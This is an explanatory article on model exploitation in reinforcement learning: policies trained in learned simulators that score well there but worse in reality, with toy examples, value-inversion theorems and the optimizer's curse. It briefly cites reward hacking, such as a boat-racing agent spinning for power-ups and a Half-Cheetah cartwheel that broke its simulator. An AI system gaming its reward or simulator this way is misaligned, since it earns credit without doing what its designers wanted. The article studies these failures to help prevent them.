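# Model exploitation in learned simulators, and how sampling temperature changes the gap between imagined and real scores

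## Training a policy inside a learned simulator

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, such as a video game or a road, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy. The program normally learns in the real environment, but researchers can replace that environment with a world model, which is learned from recorded experience and predicts what happens after a given action. A world model used this way is called a learned simulator.

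The reasons for training a policy in a learned simulator are mostly practical. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out that collecting experience is expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving and health care, where a half-trained policy can't be allowed to treat patients. Robots also wear out, and somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt, as Nvidia's Jim Fan complains in The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. Learning from real experience can also be slow. In Atari video games, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), leading methods that learn without a world model need millions of frames, or many days of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes. Engineers can write a simulator by hand if they know the physics well enough, whereas a learned simulator needs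 recordings.

By 2025 and 2026, training a policy inside a learned simulator was ordinary practice. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), from comma.ai, describes how engineers trained a driving policy this way and then put it into a real driver-assistance system, which they believed nobody had done before. In November 2026 Baidu launched Apollo World, which it already uses to train its robotaxis. According to Baidu's figures, reported in The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, it generates up to 100,000 km of driving a day, equivalent to about three years of road testing by one car with a safety driver. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar change in robotics, where world models were first used to check candidate actions and are now used for training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Ding, 2026)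 extends the approach beyond physical environments with a language model that simulates the settings in which AI agents work, across seven domains. It reports larger gains from training agents with this model than from training in the real environments alone.

### A cart in an aisle

A toy example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A warehouse aisle has squares numbered 0 to 4. A cart starts on square 0, and its dock is on square 4. At each step the cart can roll slowly, which always moves it one square, or fast, which moves it two squares but tips it over one time in five. Reaching the dock earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. The episode (one run from start to finish) ends when the cart reaches the dock or tips over.

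The state, s, is the cart's position and whether it is upright. The action, a, is rolling slowly or fast, and the reward, r, is the points. "Always roll slowly" and "always roll fast" are both policies. A policy can also be random, for example choosing fast on 30% of steps.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

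The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a slow cart that docks on its fourth step has a return of 0.9³, about 0.73. A fast cart has a return of 0.9 if it docks on its second step, but it survives both moves only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so its average return is about 0.58 and the slow policy is better.

*Reinforcement Learning* offers one interpretation of the discount factor γ, in which the episode has a 1−γ chance of stopping at each step. Such an episode lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is called the effective horizon (*POMRL* (2022) uses the phrase "effective planning horizon"). The effective horizon is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Rewards are discounted gradually rather than cut off at the horizon, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still keeps about 37% of its value. In a learned simulator, the effective horizon is roughly the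 number of consecutive predictions that a policy's score depends on.

### Fitting the model to recorded experience

Someone building a learned simulator starts with a log of transitions, each recording a state, an action, the reward and the next state. They don't know that the cart tips over one time in five. Suppose the log contains ten fast moves, and the cart tipped over in one of them.

The standard way to turn such a log into a model is maximum likelihood: pick the model under which the recorded outcomes would have been most probable. If the model gives tipping a probability q, then the probability of this particular log is q(1−q)⁹. At q = 0 that is zero, since the log contains a tip. At q = 0.2, the true value, it is 0.027, and at q = 0.1 it peaks at 0.039. So the fitted model has the cart tipping one time in ten. The fitting procedure worked exactly as it should, and the model is still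 wrong, because the log was a little lucky. (With a true rate of one in five, exactly one tip in ten moves comes up about 27% of the time.)

Real world models are neural networks with a great many parameters, θ, but the principle carries over. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, minimise

loss(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(sₙ₊₁ | sₙ, aₙ),

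where the sum runs over all the recorded transitions and p_θ is the probability that the network gives to the state that really came next. Taking logarithms turns a product of probabilities into a sum, and the minus sign turns maximising into minimising.

The network here outputs a probability distribution over next states. A network trained to predict a single next state by minimizing squared error would learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. For the fast cart, that average is a blend of "upright on square 2" and "lying on its side", a cart leaning at an angle that appears in no log. A policy trained on such predictions would never encounter a tipped cart. The distribution also needs the right shape. Chua and colleagues note that a single bell curve suits randomness with one peak, but the cart's outcomes have two. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate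 Policy Evolution*, used a mixture of several bell curves so that their model could represent events that either happen or don't.

### One imagined rollout

With the fitted model in hand, the warehouse is no longer needed. An imagined rollout of the policy "always roll fast" goes like this:

1. Take a starting state from the log: the cart upright on square 0.
2. Ask the policy for an action. It returns "fast".
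3. Give the state and the action to the model, which outputs a distribution: 0.9 for upright on square 2, 0.1 for tipped over.
4. Draw one outcome at random from that distribution. Say it is square 2. The model also predicts the reward (0) and whether the episode has ended (no).
5. Feed square 2 back in as the current state and return to step 2, until the model predicts an end or the rollout reaches a preset limit.

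The return of this rollout is the sum of its rewards, which is 1 if the second draw also leaves the cart upright and 0 if it doesn't. (From here on, rewards are undiscounted, with γ = 1.) Over many thousands of rollouts, the average return is close to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Step 5 differs from training because every prediction after the first starts from the model's own previous sample instead of a real state from the log. A bad sample therefore affects every later prediction in the rollout.

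The reward and the end of the episode are also predictions, and designers handle them in different ways. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent, which had to dodge fireballs in a video game, "died" in the simulator whenever the predicted probability of death passed 50%. They found this more stable than a random draw for such a rare event. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a simulator that generates video of robot arms, a separate image classifier labels each generated frame by whether the robot has finished its task. If the classifier is wrong, a rollout can earn a false reward even when every frame is accurate.

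### Virtual score and actual score

Ha and Schmidhuber reported a virtual score and an actual score for each policy. The virtual score is the policy's average total reward in the learned simulator, and the actual score is its average total reward in the environment that the simulator imitates. The score gap is the virtual score minus the actual score, so it is positive when the simulator overestimates the policy's reward.

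The fast cart has a virtual score of 0.81 and an actual score of 0.64, a gap of 0.17. The slow cart's virtual and actual scores are both 1. So the same simulator can score one policy correctly and overestimate another, and a single figure for its accuracy isn't enough to identify which policies it overestimates.

The "actual" environment can itself be a simulation. Ha and Schmidhuber's environments were video games. *PrimeSim* uses LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator, as its reference and takes both scores from the same 300 starting positions. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for world models, also trains policies in the learned environment and tests them in a conventional simulator, and it treats transfer to physical robots as a separate matter.

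*WoVR+* (2026) compared its world model with a real robot. For each of six pairings of a task with a policy, it ran 120 attempts in the world model and 120 on the robot, starting the imagined attempts from the real ones' opening images. The real and imagined success rates had a correlation of 0.97. That is encouraging, but correlation doesn't measure the size of the gap, since a simulator that added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate would have a correlation of 1. The comparison also took place before any reinforcement learning in the simulator, so no policy had had the chance to adapt to the simulator's errors.

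### Features or replacement

A world model can supply inputs to a policy that trains in the real environment, or it can replace that environment. Ha and Schmidhuber did both in the same paper. In their car-racing task, the policy trained on the real game, and the world model supplied only features, which are extra inputs that summarise what is likely to come next. These inputs raised the average score from 632 to 906. If the model is wrong in this setup, the policy gets poorer inputs, but the rewards still come from the real game, so the policy can't earn points that don't exist there. In their Doom task, the policy trained entirely on the model's output. Only this second setup creates a virtual score for training to raise, and it is the one discussed from here on.

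Planning with a learned model is closely related to training a policy inside one. Chua and colleagues did not train a policy. At every step, their program tried many action sequences in the model, carried out the first action of the best one in the real environment, and then planned again. The real environment corrects the state after each action, but the program still chooses among sequences by their imagined rewards.

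### Two dice

The cart's model has two different sources of uncertainty. Explanations usually illustrate the difference with dice or coins, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses a coin.

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself. Someone who knows that a die is fair still can't predict the next throw, even after watching a million more. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data reduces. If a die may be loaded, it is hard to tell after six throws whether sixes come up one time in six or one time in three. After ten thousand throws it is clear which, though each throw is still random.

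In the warehouse, the uncertainty about whether the cart will tip on a given fast move is aleatoric, and the uncertainty about whether it tips one time in ten or one time in five is epistemic. With a log of a thousand fast moves, the estimated rate would nearly always fall between 0.16 and 0.24, but the cart would still tip just as often.

A learned simulator's output can look the same whether an outcome is random or the model has too little data to predict it. A model with almost no data on a loaded die may well give each face a probability of one in six, as it would for a fair die. Chua and colleagues point out that a network trained to output a distribution captures the first kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, but misses the second, called epistemic. They used several models at once to capture the epistemic kind.

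Whether an outcome counts as chance depends on the model's inputs. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) observe in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that the result of a die throw would be predictable from exact measurements of the die's position and rotation. Similarly, a world model that receives only camera images has to treat anything that depends on something outside the frame as random.

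### Offline and online training

Offline training uses a fixed log collected with an earlier policy (random play, in the case of Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom data), and the new policy does not act in the real environment until training is over. Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent, learned its world model from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then improved its policy only on imagined rollouts. Online training repeatedly runs the current policy in the real environment, adds the results to the log, refits the model, and improves the policy on new imagined rollouts.

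The difference matters because a better policy must act differently from the old one. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions about actions that nobody took. Acting differently also changes the situations that the policy meets, which is called distribution shift. They illustrate its effect with a simpler problem, in which a learner copies the correct action for every recorded state. Let ε be the learner's error rate per step and H the length of the episode. With a fixed log, the best general guarantee on the number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner can visit new states and get correct actions for them, it grows only as Hε. For a 100-step episode and an error rate of one in a thousand, the guarantees are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring constant factors.

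Ha and Schmidhuber expected random play to be enough only for simple tasks, since in harder ones an agent has to become fairly skilled before it sees most of the world. Online training deals with that, but it is still offline between rounds of data collection, when the model stays fixed while the policy keeps changing. The engineers have to decide how much to let the policy change before they check it against the real environment again.

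## What model exploitation is and how it differs from ordinary error

Suppose a policy must choose once between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 5. The risky action gives 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 3, and the safe action is better by 2.

Now suppose the policy trains in one of three learned simulators, each with a different error. In model A the chance of winning is 0.6, so the risky action appears to be worth 6 and training settles on it. In model B the chance is 0.45, which is also wrong, but the risky action appears to be worth only 4.5, so training still settles on the safe action. Model C has the right probability but adds 2 points to every score.

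| | Safe action | Risky action | Training chooses | Virtual score | Actual score | Score gap | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality | 5 | 3 | safe | – | 5 | – | 0 |
| Model A | 5 | 6 | risky | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Model B | 5 | 4.5 | safe | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 7 | 5 | safe | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The planning loss is the actual score of the best available policy minus the actual score of the policy that training selected. *POMRL* credits the term to Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*.

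Prediction error, the distance between predicted and real outcomes, doesn't reliably indicate the size of the loss. The risky action becomes attractive once the model gives it more than a 0.5 chance of winning, so a model that predicts 0.49 causes no loss and one that predicts 0.51 causes a loss of 2 points, though their predictions are almost the same. A model in which the risky action never wins is as far from the truth as model A but causes no loss. Some prediction errors don't affect any score. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but still gives every policy the right score.

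The score gap can also be misleading. Model C has a gap of 2, but this doesn't change which action training chooses, because the model adds the same number of extra points to both. A policy can also have no gap and still choose the worse action. If the real chance of winning were 0.6 and the model put it at 0.3, training would choose the safe action, which scores 5 in both the simulator and the real environment, even though the other action would score one point more in reality.

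Training depends on whether the model ranks policies in the right order. A value inversion is a pair of policies that rank one way in the model and the other way in reality, as the safe and risky actions do in model A. If training finds the policy with the highest virtual score, but another policy is better in reality, then those two policies are an inverted pair unless their virtual scores tie.

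### A definition based on order

Bhamidipaty and colleagues turned this into a formal definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). A transition model T gives the probability of each next state after each action, and J_T(π) is the average return of policy π when T determines what happens. Everything else about the task, including the rewards, stays fixed. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

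J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

T is normally the real environment and T′ the world model, but the definition treats them symmetrically. This makes it broader than the usual meaning of exploitation, which Levine and colleagues describe informally as optimisation steering the policy towards states and actions for which the model wrongly predicts a high return. The formal definition also covers the missed opportunity above, which nobody would call exploitation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) discuss the same oddity in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, whose definition was the template for this one. They argue that complex behaviour that scores badly in training but well in reality is not much of a worry, because training is unlikely to find it.

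Dann and colleagues instead measure the size of the score gap, and look for the simulator that minimises the largest gap, in either direction, over all policies. By that measure model C (largest gap 2) is worse than model B (largest gap 1.5, on the risky action), although neither misleads training. A small largest gap is still useful because it limits how bad the chosen policy can be. If no policy's score is off by more than g, the policy that scores best in the model has a real score within 2g of the real best, since the model can overrate the first policy by at most g and underrate the second by at most g. Checking only that the best scores agree is not enough, because a model in which the safe action was worth 2 and the risky action 5 would have the right best score but the wrong best action.

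Roboticists who use world models to compare policies already pay attention to whether the models rank them correctly. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation between policies' success rates in the world model and in reality as its central measure, and the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends judging a learned environment partly by whether it preserves policy rankings. *PrimeSim* reports a correlation of 0.99 with its reference physics simulator. Even with a correlation that high, a world model can still rank two policies with similar scores in the wrong order.

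### Why nearly every imperfect model contains an inversion

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is that every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of transition models is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset. This all but rules out the ideal model, one with no inversions, in which optimising could do no harm.

A model is trivial if every policy in the set has the same score, as would happen in the example if the chance of winning were exactly 0.5. Two models are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order, including ties. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy with only slightly different action probabilities. For example, the policies that take the risky action between 20% and 30% of the time form an open set, but the two policies "always safe" and "always risky" do not.

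The theorem shows that, on an open set, no model can tie some policies that really differ and yet never reverse any pair. Such a model would be crude but safe to optimise in. This result is not a tautology, because two models can order policies differently without reversing any pair if one ties policies that the other separates.

If p is the probability of taking the risky action, the average score is 5 − 2p in reality, 5 + p in model A and 5 − 0.5p in model B. The score in B falls too slowly as p rises, but it still falls, so B ranks every pair of policies in the right order.

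Model B's error is harmless because only one quantity, p, can vary. Suppose we add a third action, waiting, which pays 0 both in reality and in B and is taken with probability q. The actual score is then 5 − 2p − 5q, and the score in B is 5 − 0.5p − 5q. B still ranks the three actions correctly. But a policy that always takes the risky action scores 3 in reality and 4.5 in B, while a policy that plays safe 75% of the time and waits 25% of the time scores 3.75 in both. B therefore inverts the order of these two policies, even though its error is the same as before.

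The general proof uses the gradient of each score, which lists the rates at which the score changes as each action probability changes. Here the gradient is (−2, −5) in reality and (−0.5, −5) in B. Because these point in different directions, some small adjustment to the policy must raise one score and lower the other. For instance, reducing p by 0.1 and increasing q by 0.03 raises the real score by 0.05 and lowers the score in B by 0.1, so the policies before and after the adjustment are an inverted pair.

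In a task with many steps, a policy's score is not a linear function of its action probabilities, because an early action affects which states come later. The score is still a ratio of polynomials in those probabilities, since a policy's values solve a set of linear equations. If the gradients of the two models' scores point in different or opposite directions at any policy in the open set, an inversion follows as above. If they point in the same direction throughout the open set, they must also align everywhere outside it, because the scores are ratios of polynomials. Any step that raises one score then raises the other, and any path that keeps one constant keeps the other constant. The two models therefore order all policies identically, which makes them equivalent, and the theorem excludes equivalent models.

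Inversions can occur even among the good or nearly deterministic policies that training might produce. The paper considers policies whose score is within some margin of the best, and policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. A policy comfortably inside either limit stays inside after any small enough adjustment, so both sets contain open subsets, and inversions still occur in them. In the three-action example, take two policies within 0.1 of the best score. The first plays safe 96% of the time and takes the risk 4% of the time, and it scores 4.92 in reality and 4.98 in B. The second plays safe 99% of the time and waits 1% of the time, and it scores 4.95 in both. The first therefore scores 0.03 lower than the second in reality but 0.03 higher in B.

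The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that every small adjustment to the action probabilities is available. A neural network with fewer parameters than there are probabilities to set can't make every such adjustment. This applies to a policy that takes camera images as input, because there are vastly more possible images than parameters. The local part of the argument still applies, however. If the gradients of the virtual and actual scores with respect to the network's parameters point in different directions, a small update can raise the virtual score and lower the actual one.

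### Finite sets of policies

A finite list of policies contains no open subset, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For imperfect reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved something reassuring about finite lists: there is always an interesting substitute for the true reward that ties some policies but never reverses a pair. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable, and the substitute reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning the kitchen then ties with doing nothing, but no combination beats one that is really better. (The result needs a small correction, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* supplies, to exclude a degenerate case.)

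No such guarantee holds for transition models. The counterexample has two states, each equally likely at the start, and in each state one of the two actions earns a point. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third takes it in only one of the states. Whatever the transition probabilities are, the first policy scores highest, the second scores zero and the third scores somewhere in between. Every transition model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, so no model can rank them differently from reality and still be safe.

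This result is less discouraging than the paper suggests. It shows that a finite policy set is not guaranteed to allow a crude but safe model, and the paper leaves open which finite sets do. The paper describes this as exploitation persisting in finite policy sets, but in the counterexample no model could mislead anyone. With a short list of candidate policies, an engineer can also test them all in the real environment and look for inversions directly.

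### How much an inversion matters

The theorem establishes that an inverted pair exists, but training may never encounter it, and the difference in scores may be negligible. In the three-action example, model B contains inversions of up to 0.75 points, but full optimisation in B still ends at the safe action with no loss. Skalse and colleagues give the same warning about their own result, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

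*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concedes that small, rare inversions are unlikely to threaten safety, and it offers a graded version of the definition. Two models are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

J_T(π) − J_T(π′) > ε and J_T′(π′) − J_T′(π) > ε.

Setting ε to zero gives the original definition. Model B with the waiting action is ε-exploitable for every ε below 0.75 and for none above it. The relaxed definition also makes it possible to prove that a model of given accuracy is never ε-exploitable if the effective horizon is within a certain limit.

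The paper includes a toy environment with three states and a maximum return of 10, in which a random search found two exploitable models. Their largest inversions were 0.66 and 4.35. The model with the smaller inversion was less accurate, with a worst prediction error of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.64 for the other. A third model, made by blending the true transitions with 30% random movement, kept the policies in the right order. The comparison covers only policies with the same action probabilities in every state. These hand-picked cases don't show how common large inversions are, but they show that ranking models by accuracy can put the one with the larger inversion first.

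The relaxed definition also has a weakness. Both differences have to exceed ε, so a large real difference doesn't count if the difference in the model is small. Suppose the risky action's winning chance in the model is 0.51, which makes it worth 5.1 there, against 5 for the safe action. This model is not ε-exploitable at ε = 0.1, but full optimisation in it still chooses the risky action and loses 2 points of real score. The definition limits how decisively a model can misrank a pair, but a narrow misranking can lose just as many points. The paper's horizon result limits this loss, because its proof bounds every policy's score gap.

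### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the policy acts in the real environment but the reward is wrong, so the policy earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. For example, the agent in a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. In model exploitation, as defined above, the error is in the predicted consequences of actions, and the reward is right. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Both failures are therefore value inversions, and the theorem above covers both.

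Any case of exploitation can be recast as a case of hacking. Given an inverted pair, π (really better) and π′ (better in the model), we can define a new reward for each state and action as how often π′ takes that action there in the real environment minus how often π does, with later steps counting for less. This rewards whatever π′ does more often, so π′ always scores higher on it than π. In the safe-or-risky example, it rewards the risky action and penalizes the safe one, so training a policy on it in the real environment would produce the same bad choice as model A. The link is purely logical, because nobody would write such a reward without already knowing the inverted pair.

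The reverse doesn't hold, because a task can have hackable rewards without having any exploitable world model. Suppose the true reward gives 1 point each time the agent presses a red button, and a mistaken reward gives 1 point each time it presses a blue one. The two rewards rank "always red" and "always blue" in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But the true reward depends only on the button, not on where the agent is. Every transition model therefore gives every policy its correct score, and no world model of this task could be exploitable.

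This difference matters when people judge a simulator's output. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze in which one imagined rollout reaches the goal in 7 steps and another reaches it in 3 by passing through a wall. Someone asked to pick the better attempt may choose the faster one, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploitation. If asked instead which rollout is more physically realistic, the same person can reject the one that passes through the wall. In the paper, the world model is trained on answers about realism.

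Model exploitation is harder to distinguish from reward hacking when the simulator also predicts the reward. A policy that scores well because a classifier mistakes its failures for successes has, strictly speaking, hacked the reward, but its results look like those of any other policy that does well only in the simulator.

### Planner overfitting and the reality gap

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) compares the problem to overfitting in ordinary machine learning, where a flexible program trained on little data learns chance patterns in its sample. Here the chance patterns are in the world model, and the flexible part is the search for a policy. Planner overfitting is largely the same failure as model exploitation, but the name identifies a cause, too many candidate policies for the amount of data, and suggests limiting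 those policies as a remedy. In model A, for example, allowing the policy to take the risky action at most half the time would reduce the loss from 2 to 1.

Such a rule can lower the real score if it excludes good policies. Arumugam and colleagues prove that the loss is at most the shortfall of the best policy still allowed, plus twice the largest gap between imagined and real scores among the allowed policies. Tightening the rule can only raise the shortfall and lower the largest gap. In experiments with random ten-state environments, they forced the policy to act at random some of the time during planning. Intermediate amounts of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the model had more data. The diagnosis doesn't fit every case, because a model that can't represent the real dynamics may contain large inversions however much data it has.

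The reality gap is an older term from robotics for the drop in performance when engineers move a controller from a simulator to a physical machine. The simulator is usually hand-written, and policies can exploit hand-written simulators too. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, for which an improved training method found a cartwheeling movement that far exceeded all previous scores and broke the simulator. But a reality gap can also occur without exploitation. A walking robot may slip more on a real floor than on the simulated one, even if training never favoured a gait that depended on the difference. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024) explain in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* that running an exploitative policy in the real environment normally produces the data needed to correct a learned model. With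 a hand-written simulator, somebody has to find the faulty physics and fix it.

### From "model bias" to "model exploitation"

The concern predates the term "model exploitation". Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, observed that the simplest way to use a learned model is to assume it is correct, and he proposed an algorithm that accounts for the model's uncertainty to prevent catastrophic failures. (The "exploiting" in his title refers to the designer's use of the uncertainty estimates.) According to the history in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the terms "model bias" and "compounding error" came into reinforcement learning from control theory and were current by the early 2010s. By 2018 researchers were writing about policies that exploit the regions where a model is uncertain. The set phrase "model exploitation" came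 after Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper and another paper in 2019.

The idea of model exploitation soon became standard in offline training. *MOPO* (2020) warned that ordinary policy optimisation may exploit regions where the model is inaccurate, and that without new data nothing will correct the mistake. In the same year, Levine and colleagues described a policy as "intentionally" producing unfamiliar states and actions. Schiewer and colleagues describe an agent that finds an inaccuracy by accident and then learns to use it. Their description is closer to what happens, since training only reinforces whatever has scored well.

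Researchers still use the terminology loosely. Dann and colleagues treat "simulator exploitation" and "reality gap" as names for one phenomenon. *RENEW* applies "model exploitation" both to agents that pass through the walls of a simulated maze and to a robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped underneath, because it had failed to model the person there. The robotaxi case would count as exploitation only if optimisation had favoured the behaviour because of the modelling error, and nothing in the paper's description suggests that it had.

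## Why optimisation favours a model's mistakes

Policies trained in a learned simulator tend to have positive score gaps, even though the simulator can underrate a policy as easily as it can overrate one. The cart in the warehouse aisle shows why. With γ = 0.9, the slow policy is worth 0.73 and the fast one 0.58. Suppose many engineers each record ten fast moves and fit a model to their own log. Their estimates of the tipping rate are right on average, but about 11% of the engineers see no tips at all. In their models the fast policy appears to be worth 0.9, so training chooses it and the gap is 0.32. With exactly one tip, the two policies tie. With two or more, the slow policy wins, and the model scores it correctly however wrong it is about fast moves. Underrating the fast policy therefore produces no gap, because training doesn't choose that policy.

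### Choosing the highest of many scores

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the recommended project tends to be worth less than its estimate.

Suppose 100 policies all have an actual score of 500, and each one's virtual score is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 100. Any given policy has a 2.3% chance of getting a virtual score more than 200 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 90%. The highest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the policy with the highest virtual score has a virtual score of about 750 and an actual score of 500.

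The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures of 0.85 standard deviations for three candidates and 1.54 for ten. For 10,000 candidates, the effect is about 3.85 standard deviations.

The proof is short. Let Vᵢ be the virtual score of policy i and μᵢ its actual score, and assume that E[Vᵢ] = μᵢ, where E is the average over possible errors. Whatever the errors turn out to be, the highest score is at least as high as any particular one:

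maxᵢ Vᵢ ≥ Vⱼ for every j.

Averaging both sides preserves the inequality, so E[maxᵢ Vᵢ] ≥ μⱼ for every j, including the best policy. Hence

E[maxᵢ Vᵢ] ≥ maxⱼ μⱼ.

The winner's actual score can't be higher than the best actual score, so on average its virtual score is at least as high as its actual score. The two averages are equal only if the best policy always gets the top virtual score or ties for it. This holds even if the errors aren't normal or independent. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) calls the difference between the two sides the selection premium.

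The premium is smaller when the alternatives share errors. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good alternatives whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is too high by half that fixed amount on average. If the errors always go the same way, the average excess is zero. Policies in one learned simulator share many errors because they pass through many of the same states. If three quarters of the error variance in the 100-policy example were common to all the policies, the individual part would have a standard deviation of 50, and the winner's excess would average about 125 points instead of 250.

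In this example the choice does no harm, since all the policies are equally good. A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the estimate is too optimistic but the decision may be sensible. If the actual scores also varied, with a standard deviation of 100, the best-looking of 100 policies would appear to be about 355 points above average, and half of that would be real. Choosing the highest estimate becomes a poor rule when some estimates are much noisier than others. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, giving noisier estimates less weight. This removes the bias if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the prior comes from.

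### Luck in the rollouts and error in the model

Engineers normally estimate a virtual score from a limited number of imagined rollouts, so a policy can look good because its rollouts were lucky or because the model is wrong about it. Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 60 and model error has a standard deviation of 80, which together give the total of 100 because the variances add (3,600 + 6,400 = 10,000). The winner's 250 extra points then split in proportion to the variances, with about 90 from luck and 160 from model error.

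Rerunning the winner in the same model with new random draws would remove the 90 points on average. The other 160 would remain after any number of rollouts, and detecting them requires the real environment or at least a model that doesn't share the mistake. Running many more rollouts of every policy before choosing removes the luck, but the choice then depends on model error alone, so the winner's model error rises from 160 points to about 200.

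### Leaving the recorded data

Engineers usually check a world model by its validation loss, which is its average prediction error on recorded transitions held back from training. Those transitions come from the same log as the training data, so the average reflects the situations that the data-collecting policy met. Suppose a robot arm spent 1% of its recorded steps near the edge of a table, and the model gets half of its predictions wrong there and none anywhere else. Its validation error is 0.5%. If a new policy spends half its time near the edge, the model is wrong on 25% of steps, 50 times as often, but the validation loss doesn't change.

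Optimisation pushes the policy towards states where the model's errors raise its imagined reward. If the model wrongly predicts that objects never fall off the edge, working near the edge earns extra imagined reward. *Mismatched No More*, by Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, points out that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits.

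Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the problem to what reinforcement learning borrowed from system identification. In system identification, engineers design experiments to cover everything a machine might do, fit a model to the data, and then use it for any task. Reinforcement learning also fits a model, but to data collected along paths towards one goal. Lambert and colleagues took models trained while a cart balanced a pole at the centre of a track, and used them to plan movements to other positions. The physics was the same, but performance fell at positions where there was little data.

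A check can also miss the shift because it runs on the wrong inputs. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested planning in a small mock-up of a two-room environment that looked almost identical to the real one. In the model's internal representation, the mock-up's images were 25 times further from the training images than the training images were from each other, and planning did worse than random actions. A test of whether the model could locate the agent still gave near-perfect results because it used images from the real environment.

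The same thing happens when the simulator is a program written by a language model. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes how checking such a program against randomly sampled transitions can miss a faulty rule, because the sample may never trigger it. If a rule applies to one sampled transition in 1,000, a test of 1,000 transitions misses it 37% of the time. A player trying to win may run into that rule in every game.

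### Objective mismatch

Training the model rewards accurate predictions, while training the policy rewards a high score. Lambert and colleagues called this difference objective mismatch. To measure how much it matters, they trained 1,000 models of the cart and pole and 2,400 of the Half-Cheetah, and used each model with Chua and colleagues' planner to control the corresponding task. They then calculated the correlation between the average reward over ten trials and the likelihood that the model assigned to each of three sets of recorded transitions. If prediction accuracy determined control performance, the correlations would be close to 1.

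| Transitions used to measure likelihood | Cart and pole | Half-Cheetah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| From the planner's own runs | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Spread across the possible states | −0.06 | 0.19 |

The correlation for expert Half-Cheetah runs is very low because the results fall into two clusters, which the paper links to early trials in which the robot failed and could not recover. Even excluding that result, the correlations Lambert and colleagues report are too weak to justify choosing a model by its likelihood alone.

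They also tried to make a model worse for planning without making its predictions less accurate. They started with a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward, with a heavy penalty for any drop in likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. Because this was a deliberate attack, it proves that such models exist but not that ordinary training often produces them. The experiments also measured only real reward, so they don't show whether the planner exploited the model's errors or simply planned badly.

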